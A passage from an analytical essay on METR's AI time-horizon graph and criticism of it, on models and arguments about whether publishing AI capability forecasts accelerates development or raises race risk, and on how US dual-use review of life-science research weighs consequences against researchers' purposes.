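METR did not comment before Transformer published the article, but METR's paper and Kwa's note address much of its criticism. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. On METR's private internal coding problems, models performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted. This is some evidence against memorisation, though the sample was small. Kwa agreed that top engineers would be faster than METR's testers. He also pointed out a bias in the other direction, since counting failed human attempts would increase the estimated task lengths.

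The most important disagreement is about the slope. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven, because experts may save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. Kwa answers that the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even an error that grows with task length has a limited effect on the doubling time.

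A rough calculation supports Kwa on the long-run trend. If the human times were accurate for the shortest tasks but five times too long for the longest, a 10,000-fold rise in the measured horizon would be a 2,000-fold rise in the true one, or 11 doublings instead of 13.3. The doubling time would increase from 207 days to about 250. But the same error matters much more over a shorter range. The measured horizon rose 72-fold from GPT-4's roughly 4 minutes to Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes. If the error grew fivefold over that range, the true rise would be only 14-fold and the doubling time about 60% longer. Kwa reports a similar concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham, who noted that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025.

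In a later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human task times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger testers, a pattern that could change the doubling time.

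Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on the graph.

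Witkin's criticisms are strong objections to quoting a model's horizon as a fact about "humans" in general, but weaker objections to the finding that models have improved exponentially on tasks like METR's. The graph is less reliable for judging whether the pace changed after 2024 than for showing the trend since 2019.

### Who used the graph, and how carefully

OpenAI and Anthropic competed for higher time horizons, according to The Star. Anthropic also cited the graph's doubling time in its public argument about AI that builds AI. Ranking models by time horizon ignores the error bars, and Kwa says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

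OpenAI and Google have also published horizons for real work inside their companies. Naam compared these with horizons inferred from the models' Epoch Capabilities Index scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal figures address two of METR's main caveats, reliability and realism. The gap is a good reason not to use the graph to predict how much office or research work AI can take over, though it doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

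The clearest documented way the graph reaches officials is through scientific advice. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls the graph a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*, though a citation there is weak evidence that the graph affected policy. Fox keeps one important caveat, describing the horizon as a measure of task complexity.

Safety researchers used the trend in their calculations. The AI Futures Project called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" and used it in its timeline models. Its members adjusted the results for mistakes in the models. But Kwa points out that one parameter, how much easier each successive doubling gets, can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that past data provide little evidence of its value. The forum post *METR Time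 Horizons* reported that recent models' horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, but warned that this could be an artefact of measuring only coding, which AI developers focus on.

There is much less evidence that the graph influenced investors. The Star's article describes their interest and repeats the joke that the chart is holding up the global stock market, but it names no fund that bought or sold anything because of the chart. It also says that chief executives radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, without naming any of them. If they relied on the graph, they ignored METR's explanation that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job.

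*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses METR's trend carefully to study a commercial question, whether companies will write their own software with AI instead of buying it. It extends the trend to tasks lasting a day, a week, a month and a year. It states that a time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, excludes models with horizons above 16 hours, and describes its dates as extrapolations rather than forecasts of when products will be replaced. On the ladder of uptake, the study uses the trend as a parameter and keeps the caveats.

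Whether 50% success is good enough depends on the user. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, which followed the Mythos result, contrasts a research team with a company that sends AI output straight to customers. The team can check each result and discard the failures, so it may gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time. The company may need a success rate of 95% or more. Some uses would require 99%, but METR's task suite is too small to measure the horizon at that level.

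### What the uses reveal about METR

METR was founded in 2023, when its staff left another AI safety nonprofit to provide independent evaluations of leading models. Most of its money comes from private philanthropies, and AI companies give it computing credits but no cash. Its researchers told the New York Times that they weren't hoping for any particular result and wanted policymakers and the public to understand AI progress in time to make good decisions. People who wanted AI to advance faster nevertheless took METR's best-known chart as a sign of commercial promise.

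The people who use METR's work are a poor guide to its purpose. Judging by the chart's most enthusiastic users, METR would seem to exist to promote AI. In 2025, however, it ran a randomised trial in which software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster but were actually 19% slower. AI sceptics seized on this as proof that the coding revolution was mostly hype. METR's purpose presumably hadn't changed between the two studies, but their findings differed and were useful to different people.

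How people use a graph can still be relevant to its producer's responsibility, even if it doesn't reveal the producer's purpose. By early 2026 METR knew how people misread the graph, and it responded with a note on limitations, a long list of answers on its website and a warning about the 16-hour ceiling. It also kept publishing new time horizons, which is consistent with wanting to warn people about rapid progress and accepting that some of them would take the warning as a reason to invest.

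## Models and estimates of whether publishing forecasts speeds up AI

METR kept publishing time horizons after investors had begun to treat them as good news. That was sensible only if the benefit of warning people outweighed the harm of encouraging investors. The harm is that publishing could speed up AI development, which would leave people less time to make it safe.

Publishing a forecast could speed up AI in two ways. It could persuade investors, companies and students that AI will soon be more valuable than they thought, so that money and talent arrive earlier. It could also help researchers choose what to work on. For example, a scaling law helps a developer decide how to allocate its compute, and detailed test results show where models are weakest. The second effect depends more on the reasoning behind a forecast than on the predicted date. Someone who expects powerful AI soon because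 two techniques would work well together could publish the date and keep the techniques private, but then nobody else could check the forecast properly.

### The overhang debate of 2020

In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, published *Are we in an AI overhang?* on the forum LessWrong. He defined an overhang as a period when people can build a far more powerful AI system but haven't, because nobody has realised it is possible. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, which he estimated had cost $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and about the same on capital investment, so any of them could afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger than GPT-3. Jones feared that GPT-3 would trigger such projects within months.

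He meant this as a warning, but an executive at Google could have read it as a business case. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, added to that case in the comments, arguing that Google and DeepMind had the money to overtake OpenAI but didn't share its belief that simple models would keep improving as they grew. Another reader worried about drawing attention to the comment, calling it "essentially a persuasive essay" for competing with OpenAI. The reply was that executives hardly needed an essay to wonder why a competitor had something they lacked, and that OpenAI had given them much more compelling evidence by offering access to GPT-3. Someone else pointed out that acting on an idea is harder than having it, as with carmakers, who had known for years that the future was electric but had been very slow to switch.

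Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* still brought the post to a general technology audience that month. A LessWrong moderator promoted the post on the forum after deciding that this would add little to the risk. The moderator reasoned that many people in machine learning already held the view, that the post had already spread widely, and that open discussion could help people who cared about safety to coordinate.

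Nine months later, Jones called his post "shrill" and said that reality had substantially undershot his fears. Convincing the people with the budgets had been much harder than he expected. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 67 times as much. OpenAI, rather than one of the rivals Jones had worried about, released GPT-4 in March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3.

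Gwern thought that by 2022 DeepMind and Google had moved a long way towards scaling because the results had been too good to ignore. The rivals eventually behaved much as Jones had predicted, but they could learn from GPT-3 itself and would probably have done the same if he had written nothing. Jones himself made the clearest change of plan in the thread, dropping what he was doing after GPT-3 and moving into AI safety.

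### Christiano's case for sharing

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that sharing information about what AI systems can and cannot do reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it also attracts investment. He had helped start the evaluation team that became METR and wrote at its request, but he gave only his own views. He defended publishing test tasks, results and discussions of AI agents' strengths and weaknesses, along with small improvements in agent design that would be hard to separate from the results. METR builds its time horizons from this kind of information, although Christiano wasn't writing about forecasts.

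He argued that developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions. For instance, they might wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond largely to what AI can do. He believed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

He thought publication would do less harm by speeding up AI than people feared. Those who build language models already know them well, so publication mostly informs outsiders. The companies racing ahead were also already short of chips and trained researchers, which limited how much extra enthusiasm could speed them up. And he thought some of the progress gained today would be offset by slower progress later. If few people are working on AI agents, easy improvements accumulate that developers will make quickly once they have funding, so making those improvements now leaves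 fewer for later.

Christiano put rough numbers on this borrowing. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would give back about half a day later. He also guessed that an extra day once AI is very powerful would be worth about two of today's, because researchers could study systems closer to the dangerous ones and governments would be paying more attention. If r is the number of days returned and v is the value of a later day measured in today's days, the net effect of one day's acceleration is

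r × v − 1

With r = 0.5 and v = 2, the trade breaks even. Christiano was sympathetic to any value of r from 0 to 0.9. If v stays at 2, the world loses the equivalent of one day when r = 0 and gains the equivalent of 0.8 days when r = 0.9. The table also includes other values of v and a case in which early progress leads to more progress later, which makes r negative.

| Days returned later (r) | Later day worth 1 of today's | Worth 2 | Worth 4 |
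|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If every kind of progress happened a day earlier, powerful AI would arrive exactly a day earlier, so r must average zero across all of them, and positive values for some kinds must be offset by negative values for others. Christiano thought r was positive for software and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware.

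That distinction matters for compute forecasts. If a projection persuades a developer to buy more of the chips already on sale, the developer gets a larger model next year but must then wait for manufacturers to expand, so it loses some of the time it gained. If the projection instead persuades a manufacturer to build a factory earlier, every developer can buy more chips for years afterwards, and the acceleration grows.

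Christiano guessed that the benefits of sharing capability information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. He called this a wild guess, and he had no data for the half day or the factor of two either. The numbers are useful mainly for working out which of his beliefs would have to be wrong to change his conclusion.

### Testing the guesses

If extra investment exactly broke even, acceleration would cause no net loss, but Christiano leaned towards thinking that such investment was somewhat harmful. Suppose a later day is worth 1.6 of today's and half of each day lost to acceleration is recovered later. Each day of acceleration then causes a net loss of 0.2 days, and benefits 5 to 10 times as large would be worth 1 to 2 days. If nothing is recovered, the loss is a full day, which equals the benefits at the low end of his range and is half the benefits at the high end.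 If another half day is lost later (r = −0.5), the loss is 1.8 days, and only benefits near the top of his range exceed it. The case for publishing therefore depends heavily on the borrowing argument unless the benefits of understanding are near the top of his range.

Readers raised several objections to the borrowing argument. One said that early work on agents would also teach developers how to get more out of later, stronger models, which would reduce r. Another noted that the argument assumes the next jump in capability won't already be catastrophic; if it were, nobody would survive to use the time regained later.

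Some developments since 2023 also count against the original numbers. Christiano expected lost time to be regained later because agents were neglected, and he said that less would be regained in heavily funded areas. Agents are no longer neglected. OpenAI, for example, now tracks how much of its own research its agents finish unaided. AI is also much more powerful now than in 2023, which has probably lowered v, the value of a day when AI is very powerful relative to a day now. If a day now is already worth as much as a later one, acceleration is a net loss at any r below 1.

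Publishing may still be the right choice. More companies and governments now have to make decisions about powerful AI, so accurate information could also be worth more than it was in 2023. But anyone using Christiano's figures today would need to estimate them again.

Christiano also argued separately that better agents might be good for safety. Agents built from language models work in steps that people can read, and he considered this much safer than training a system end to end and hoping it pursues the right goal. A critic in the thread replied that the fastest way to build better agents would be end-to-end training on complicated tasks. The rapid expansion of reinforcement learning since then supports the critic, but Christiano was right that models would keep gaining from written reasoning, as today's reasoning models do. The critic still favoured sharing information about capabilities,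 since the benefits of understanding don't depend on whether agents are a safe design.

Another reader worried that developers would compete for the best result on the team's tests, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task, without naming the model. The team said that its first report gave only the number of agents that had completed each task, which had a similar effect. METR later published a horizon for each named model, and OpenAI and Anthropic competed over these horizons. It is hard to know whether this made the companies develop AI faster, because they were already competing for customers.

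Participants in the thread also discussed whether the information would have come out anyway. Publishing something that others would soon have published does little to speed up AI and brings little benefit. Leading developers already know how fast their own training compute is growing, so publishing the trend probably speeds them up very little. Investors and officials have fewer other sources of this information, so both the harms and the benefits of publishing are more likely to come through them.

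### When rivals can see each other's capabilities

Publishing forecasts could also make AI more dangerous without making it arrive sooner. A developer that learns a rival is close behind might take less care with safety to stay ahead.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful military technology, such as advanced AI. Each state i starts with a capability xᵢ, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety reduces performance, so the state's performance in the race is kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ. The winner then uses the technology, which succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states equally.

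A state gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins and succeeds. The parameter η is enmity, or how much a state minds losing. At η = 0.9, a rival's success is worth only a tenth as much as its own. The expected payoff to state i is

sᵢ × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × P(j wins)

and its chance of winning is

P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

The decisiveness parameter m describes how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning the race. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance, regardless of performance. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 65% of the time at m = 6 and 88% of the time at m = 20. As m approaches infinity, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100%.

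Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) examined that last case in *Racing to the Precipice*, the report version of a paper published in 2016. They modelled several teams racing to build the first AI and found that extra teams and extra enmity could increase the danger. They were surprised to find that the teams' information about each other also increased it.

An example with η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44 shows why information can matter so much when the better performer always wins. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.4. If each state knows only its own capability, x, its equilibrium level of safety is x / (1 + η). The leader's safety level is then 0.74, so the chance of disaster is 26%, whatever the rival's capability.

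Suppose both capabilities are public and the rival has 1.3. The rival values the leader's success at only a tenth of its own, so it would cut its safety to a tenth of the leader's in order to win. To stay ahead even then, the leader must limit its own safety to the gap divided by η, or 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11. Publishing the capabilities therefore raises the chance of disaster sharply, to 89%. But if the rival has only 0.4, the leader can choose full safety and still win, so publishing them removes the risk.

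Emery-Xu and colleagues found that adding luck changes the balance. If a small lead hardly improves a state's chance of winning, it has little reason to give up safety for one. In an evenly matched public race, for example, each state chooses a safety level of 2 / (m × η), or full safety if that is more than 1. Solving the payoff equations for three known gaps in capability, again with η = 0.9, gives these chances of disaster:

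| Known gap in capability | m = 2 | m = 6 | m → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 5% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 17% | 0% |

Luck helps most in close races. It adds a little risk to lopsided ones, because the weaker state, which takes less care, sometimes wins.

The paper's simulation averages over all possible pairs of rivals, with the same values of η and μ. Private information is more dangerous than public information when decisiveness, m, is below 6, because weak states still cut corners when they can't see how far behind they are. Public information becomes more dangerous above m = 6. At that value, a lead of 0.5 is enough to win 95% of the time, so the race has to be quite predictable before publishing makes things worse.

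In the third information case, neither state knows its own capability or the other's, and this is never more dangerous than private information. Taken literally, the result implies that a developer would be at least as safe if it didn't test its own AI systems. But the model represents safety only as performance that a state gives up. Real developers also need to know what a system can do before they can choose the right safeguards, and the model omits this benefit of testing.

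The researchers illustrate the cases with two historical examples. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, so accurate public information might have prevented some of that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 instead intensified competition by showing the United States that a close rival had gone ahead, and President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite project priority again. These examples fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

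The model is relevant to capability measures because time horizons and ECI scores let developers compare themselves with their rivals. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that leading AI labs regularly published their results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model. They took this as a sign that AI progress was uncertain enough to discourage a race to the bottom. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, which makes it somewhat like the leader in the model and gives it a reason to look closely at published comparisons.

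A forecast could also change how decisive the rivals think the race is (m). The researchers suggest that states expecting rapid progress probably also believe m is high, and warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could increase risk. A smooth trend line can make it seem that spending more reliably produces a better model. If two evenly matched rivals in a public race came to believe that m was 6 rather than 2, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 63%, even if they had learned nothing new about each other.

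The model is of little use for estimating how much publishing forecasts speeds up AI. Capabilities are fixed at the start, so a forecast can't attract money or talent, and there is no arrival date to bring forward. The basic version also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the researchers let the loser's safety matter too, the risk went up, partly because each state bore less of the harm from its own carelessness. They caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

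*Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) models contests in which the leader's effort makes the other player's effort either less or more effective. Uncertainty lowers effort in the first case and raises it in the second, and the effect of disclosing information also depends on which case applies. In AI, a leader might hold rivals back by hiring the best researchers, or help them by publishing methods they can copy. Both happen, so it isn't obvious which case applies. More effort also wouldn't necessarily mean more danger, because a developer could put the extra effort into safety.

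### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome being predicted. The paper mainly concerns machine-learning models whose predictions guide decisions and so change the data developers later use to retrain them. The same idea applies to a published forecast that people act on.

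A forecast is performatively stable if it is accurate about the world that results from people acting on it. A simple equation shows how this can happen:

outcome = a + b × forecast

Here a is what would happen if people ignored the forecast, and b is how strongly people respond to it. Suppose AI companies would spend $100 billion without a forecast, and each $1 billion in the forecast makes them spend another $0.5 billion. A forecast of $100 billion then leads to spending of $150 billion. If the forecaster raises the forecast to $150 billion, they spend $175 billion. If the forecaster keeps updating the forecast to match spending, both approach a / (1 − b), which is $200 billion. A forecast of $200 billion would be correct, and it would have caused half of the spending.

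A forecast can prove accurate because the forecaster understood the trend, or because enough people believed the forecast to make it come true. These explanations have very different implications for how much publishing the forecast sped up AI. A track record doesn't show which one is correct, so even an excellent record is no evidence that a forecast was harmless.

Forecasts can also reduce spending by serving as warnings. If each extra $1 billion in the forecast leads governments to block $0.5 billion of spending, then b is −0.5 and the stable forecast is about $67 billion. A forecaster who had publicly predicted $100 billion would look wrong because governments had acted on the warning. AI forecasts probably have both effects, since investors and regulators read the same ones, and b is the net effect.

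Perdomo and colleagues worked out conditions under which repeated retraining settles in this way. Broadly, the predictions' influence has to be small enough. In the equation above, the forecasts never settle if b is 1 or more. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of later research, describes extensions that cover several predictors retraining at the same time and people losing trust after inaccurate predictions. Both seem relevant to AI, where several organisations forecast the same thing and one of them could lose its influence after a conspicuous mistake.

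*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines what happens when predictions strongly influence the outcome they predict. It assumes that at least a small part of the outcome, such as a product's real quality, doesn't depend on the prediction. Something similar must be true of AI progress, because confident investors can fund more attempts, but their belief alone can't make a chip faster or a training method work.

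Semiconductors are the usual historical comparison. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and projected the trend ten years ahead. In 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to two years. From the 1990s, the industry published detailed roadmaps of the improvements that future generations of chips would need. Each generation requires machines, materials and design software from many companies, and a supplier that is ready too early or too late can lose a lot of money. A shared schedule made it safer for each supplier to invest. It also gave chipmakers a pace to keep up with, because they expected their competitors to follow the schedule.

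The roadmaps almost certainly helped coordinate the industry, but it is harder to say how much slower chips would have improved without them. The people who wrote them also had unusual control over the outcome, because many worked for the companies that would have to carry out the plan. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is closer to a semiconductor roadmap in this respect than METR's or Epoch's trend lines are, because OpenAI can assign engineers and order chips to meet its target, while outside forecasters can only influence a developer's plans.

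Christiano guessed at the size of the acceleration, and the contest and prediction models show how publishing could change behaviour, but none of them measures how much forecasts have sped up AI. To measure that, a researcher would need to find cases where a forecast changed but AI didn't. METR's correction of March 2026 comes close, because it lowered some horizons by up to a fifth while the models stayed the same. If AI companies' share prices or chip orders had moved in response, that would be good evidence that METR's graph affects investment. The publication of a new model's horizon is a poorer test, because investors are also reacting to the model.

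Even this test could miss a large effect. A correction of a fifth is small next to METR's error bars, so investors could reasonably have ignored it while still relying on the overall trend. Share prices also wouldn't show whether a student had gone into AI research because of the graph, and that student might not affect the pace of development for years.

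## How dual-use review in the life sciences treats content and purpose

Biologists have had a similar argument for more than twenty years about whether to publish results that could do harm when nobody can measure the harm in advance. Governments, funders and journals have set up dual-use reviews to decide such cases. Reviewers mostly consider what other people could do with the results and give very little weight to the researchers' reasons for doing the work.

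### What reviewers have to judge

Almost any finding in biology could help someone do harm, so a review of all dual-use research would cover nearly the whole field. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) recounts how the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, responded in 2007 by defining a smaller category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). DURC is research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety, agriculture, animals, the environment or materiel.

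The word "directly" in the definition excludes most of biology. A study of how cells absorb proteins might help a weapons maker, but only after years of further research, so it isn't dual-use research of concern (DURC). The definition doesn't mention the researchers' aims. Whether they want to find a vaccine or win a prize, reviewers must still assess what other people could do with the work.

When the United States Government (2024) rewrote its policy, it replaced "directly" with the more precise condition that someone could misapply the results "with no, or only minor, modification". It also explained that an outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if scientists in the relevant field would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, meaning more than a technical possibility but less than high confidence.

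The 2024 policy mentions purpose only in its definition of dual-use research in general, which it describes as research "conducted for legitimate purposes" whose results people can use for good or harm. Research must therefore have a legitimate purpose to count as dual-use, so showing that a project has one can't exempt it from review. Shea (2007), in *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, had already told the US Congress that research meant to improve public health could produce results that help someone make a biological weapon.

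Reviewers weigh the expected benefits of research against its risks, so they have to estimate what the work will probably achieve. This differs from judging its purpose, because a sincere researcher can run a useless experiment, and one who cares only about promotion can discover a treatment.

### From seven kinds of experiment to a funding ban

The modern debate began after Australian scientists reported in 2001 that, while trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents, they had accidentally made a mouse virus much deadlier, even to immunised mice. Other scientists worried that the same technique might work on viruses that infect people. Later that year someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and in 2003, 32 journal editors agreed to modify or reject papers if the potential harm of publishing them outweighed the benefit.

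The US National Academies' report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, released in late 2003 and usually dated 2004, recommended reviewing seven kinds of experiments before they started: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, create resistance to useful drugs, make a microbe more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or enable someone to turn it into a weapon. Each category describes a result, so the Australian work would have needed review if someone had foreseen its outcome, even though nobody involved wanted a deadlier virus.

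The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004, but didn't turn the board's 2007 proposals into a policy for funding agencies until 2012. It added rules for universities and other institutions in 2014, and guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017. A 2024 policy combined all three. Its main category covered research that involved a listed microbe or toxin, was likely to produce one of nine listed effects, and met the definition of dual use research of concern. A stricter category covered research involving pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

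Universities had spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 but never did. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a revised or new policy within 120 days and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain of function means a genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, and such changes often occur naturally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy. By 9 May no other agency had told researchers how it would apply the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

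The United States Government (2026) approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes closely resemble the 2004 list, but the new policy drops weaponisation and adds making people, animals or plants more susceptible to an agent and recreating an extinct or eradicated one. If a project only might have such an outcome, an independent body must first review it and make sure it stays outside the ban.

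The word "seeks" gives researchers' aims a small role, but it refers to the result they want from the experiment, not to how they plan to use that result. A scientist who tries to make a virus more transmissible in order to test a vaccine is still seeking a more transmissible virus. A project without such an aim is still covered if it carries a substantial risk of the same outcome. The policy does allow reviewers to weigh the benefit of developing treatments and vaccines against the possible harm.

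Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a proposal falls outside it, and a researcher or institution that makes a false one can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government gave agencies 180 days, until January 2027, to write their detailed guidance. The suspension from 2025 remains in force until they have done so and the review system exists.

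Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach centred on consequences. The new approach can cover dangerous experiments on microbes that nobody had thought to list, but lists are easy to apply. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an official summary by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, calls the earlier policies "complex and subjective" and the new one "a single, clear standard". Reviewers still have to decide what could have significant negative consequences, which is at least as subjective as deciding what counts as dual-use research of concern (DURC).

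The new policy also counts among the possible harms information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. It mostly exempts purely computational research, even when that research uses software to design new biological agents, but it applies once someone proposes to make such an agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor the combination of AI and biology but did not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

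### The dispute over two bird-flu papers

In 2011, two research groups submitted papers on whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent theirs to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent theirs to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely passed between people.

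The US government asked the NSABB to review both papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would help someone repeat the work. It considered the possible harm unusually large. Meanwhile, the government was looking for a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The board could only advise, so the final decision was up to the researchers and the journals.

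In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers announced a pause in this kind of work, and the pause lasted a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February heard unpublished information about the experiments and concluded that the journals should publish the papers in full, after some work on how to explain them to the public.

The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The board said that the revised papers did not seem to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and that there was new evidence that such findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. It also gave weight to the free exchange of information, which countries depend on to prepare for a flu pandemic. Both papers appeared within three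 months.

Hardly anyone suspected either group of wanting to make a weapon. The scientists justified their work as essential for protecting public health, and many scholars questioned that justification (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023, *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*). The critics doubted that the benefit to public health was worth the risk of creating a potentially pandemic virus, so they could accept that the scientists were sincere and still want the papers cut.

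The researchers' purpose can't explain the votes either. Both groups gave the same public-health justification, but six board members who supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper opposed it for Fouchier's. The board also reversed its advice within four months. The researchers' aims stayed the same over that time, but the text of the papers and the board's information about the risks and benefits changed.

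A statement of purpose is also easy to add. In 2005, researchers published a reconstruction of the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic. Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that the researchers added a passage late in the revisions that mentioned historical curiosity but called protecting public health their fundamental purpose. They may well have meant it, but the passage did not change how dangerous the experiment was, and a reader of the earlier draft would have had to guess at their motives.

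### Defining dual use by intention or by consequence

Philosophers have disagreed about whether the definition of dual use should include intentions. In 2007, Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid described the dual-use dilemma as a problem for a researcher who means to do good but whose work could help someone who means to do harm. This difference in intentions makes it clear who is to blame for an attack. It also explains why the researcher still faces an ethical question, since a person can be partly responsible for harm that others do with their help.

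John Forge argued in 2010 that whether something is dual use should depend on whether people have the ability and the will to use it for bad ends, not just on whether a bad use is possible. He proposed a provisional definition based on how great the risk or threat is that someone will turn the research, technology or object into a weapon. Purpose still matters in this definition, because it excludes things designed as weapons.

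The two approaches agree about the bird-flu papers, which had well-meaning authors and could conceivably have helped a terrorist. They differ more in what a reviewer would have to find out. Under Forge's approach, a reviewer needs to know who might read the paper, what equipment they have and how much they want to do harm. The reviewer's assessment can change even if the paper doesn't, for example when laboratory equipment becomes cheaper. A definition based on intentions is more stable, but it does little to help a reviewer decide which of two equally well-meant papers is more dangerous.

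Both approaches are meant to keep the category from growing too large. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of a kitchen knife, which has good and bad uses, but it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible for a stabbing. They suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, through either malice or negligence. Including negligence matters because a laboratory accident can start an epidemic.

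### How far reviewers agree

A test based on consequences is only useful if different reviewers reach similar answers. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) studied whether they do, with 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students of synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for new purposes. The study used four real projects from iGEM, an international student competition. One aimed to protect crops from bacterial disease, and another to produce psilocybin more cheaply for research into mental illness.

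Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project's DURC risk from 1 to 5, after reading a description of four to eight pages and working through questions adapted from US government guidance. On some projects, their ratings covered four of the five scores. They also disagreed about which precautions the teams should take, from a list of eight that ranged from extra training to stopping the project.

The study probably overstates disagreement across biology as a whole. Greene and colleagues picked projects that were worrying enough to deserve a review but that they expected reviewers to assess differently. None of the four involved a listed agent, so US policy at the time did not require a review. The sample was also small, and the experts worked alone, whereas real reviewers discuss each case. But institutions need expert judgement most in borderline cases, and the 2026 policy has removed the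 list that used to settle many of them.

Discussion can bring the members of one board together without making different boards agree. Suppose 40% of qualified reviewers would call a project DURC, and each university picks five of them at random and takes a majority vote. The probability that a board calls the project DURC is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

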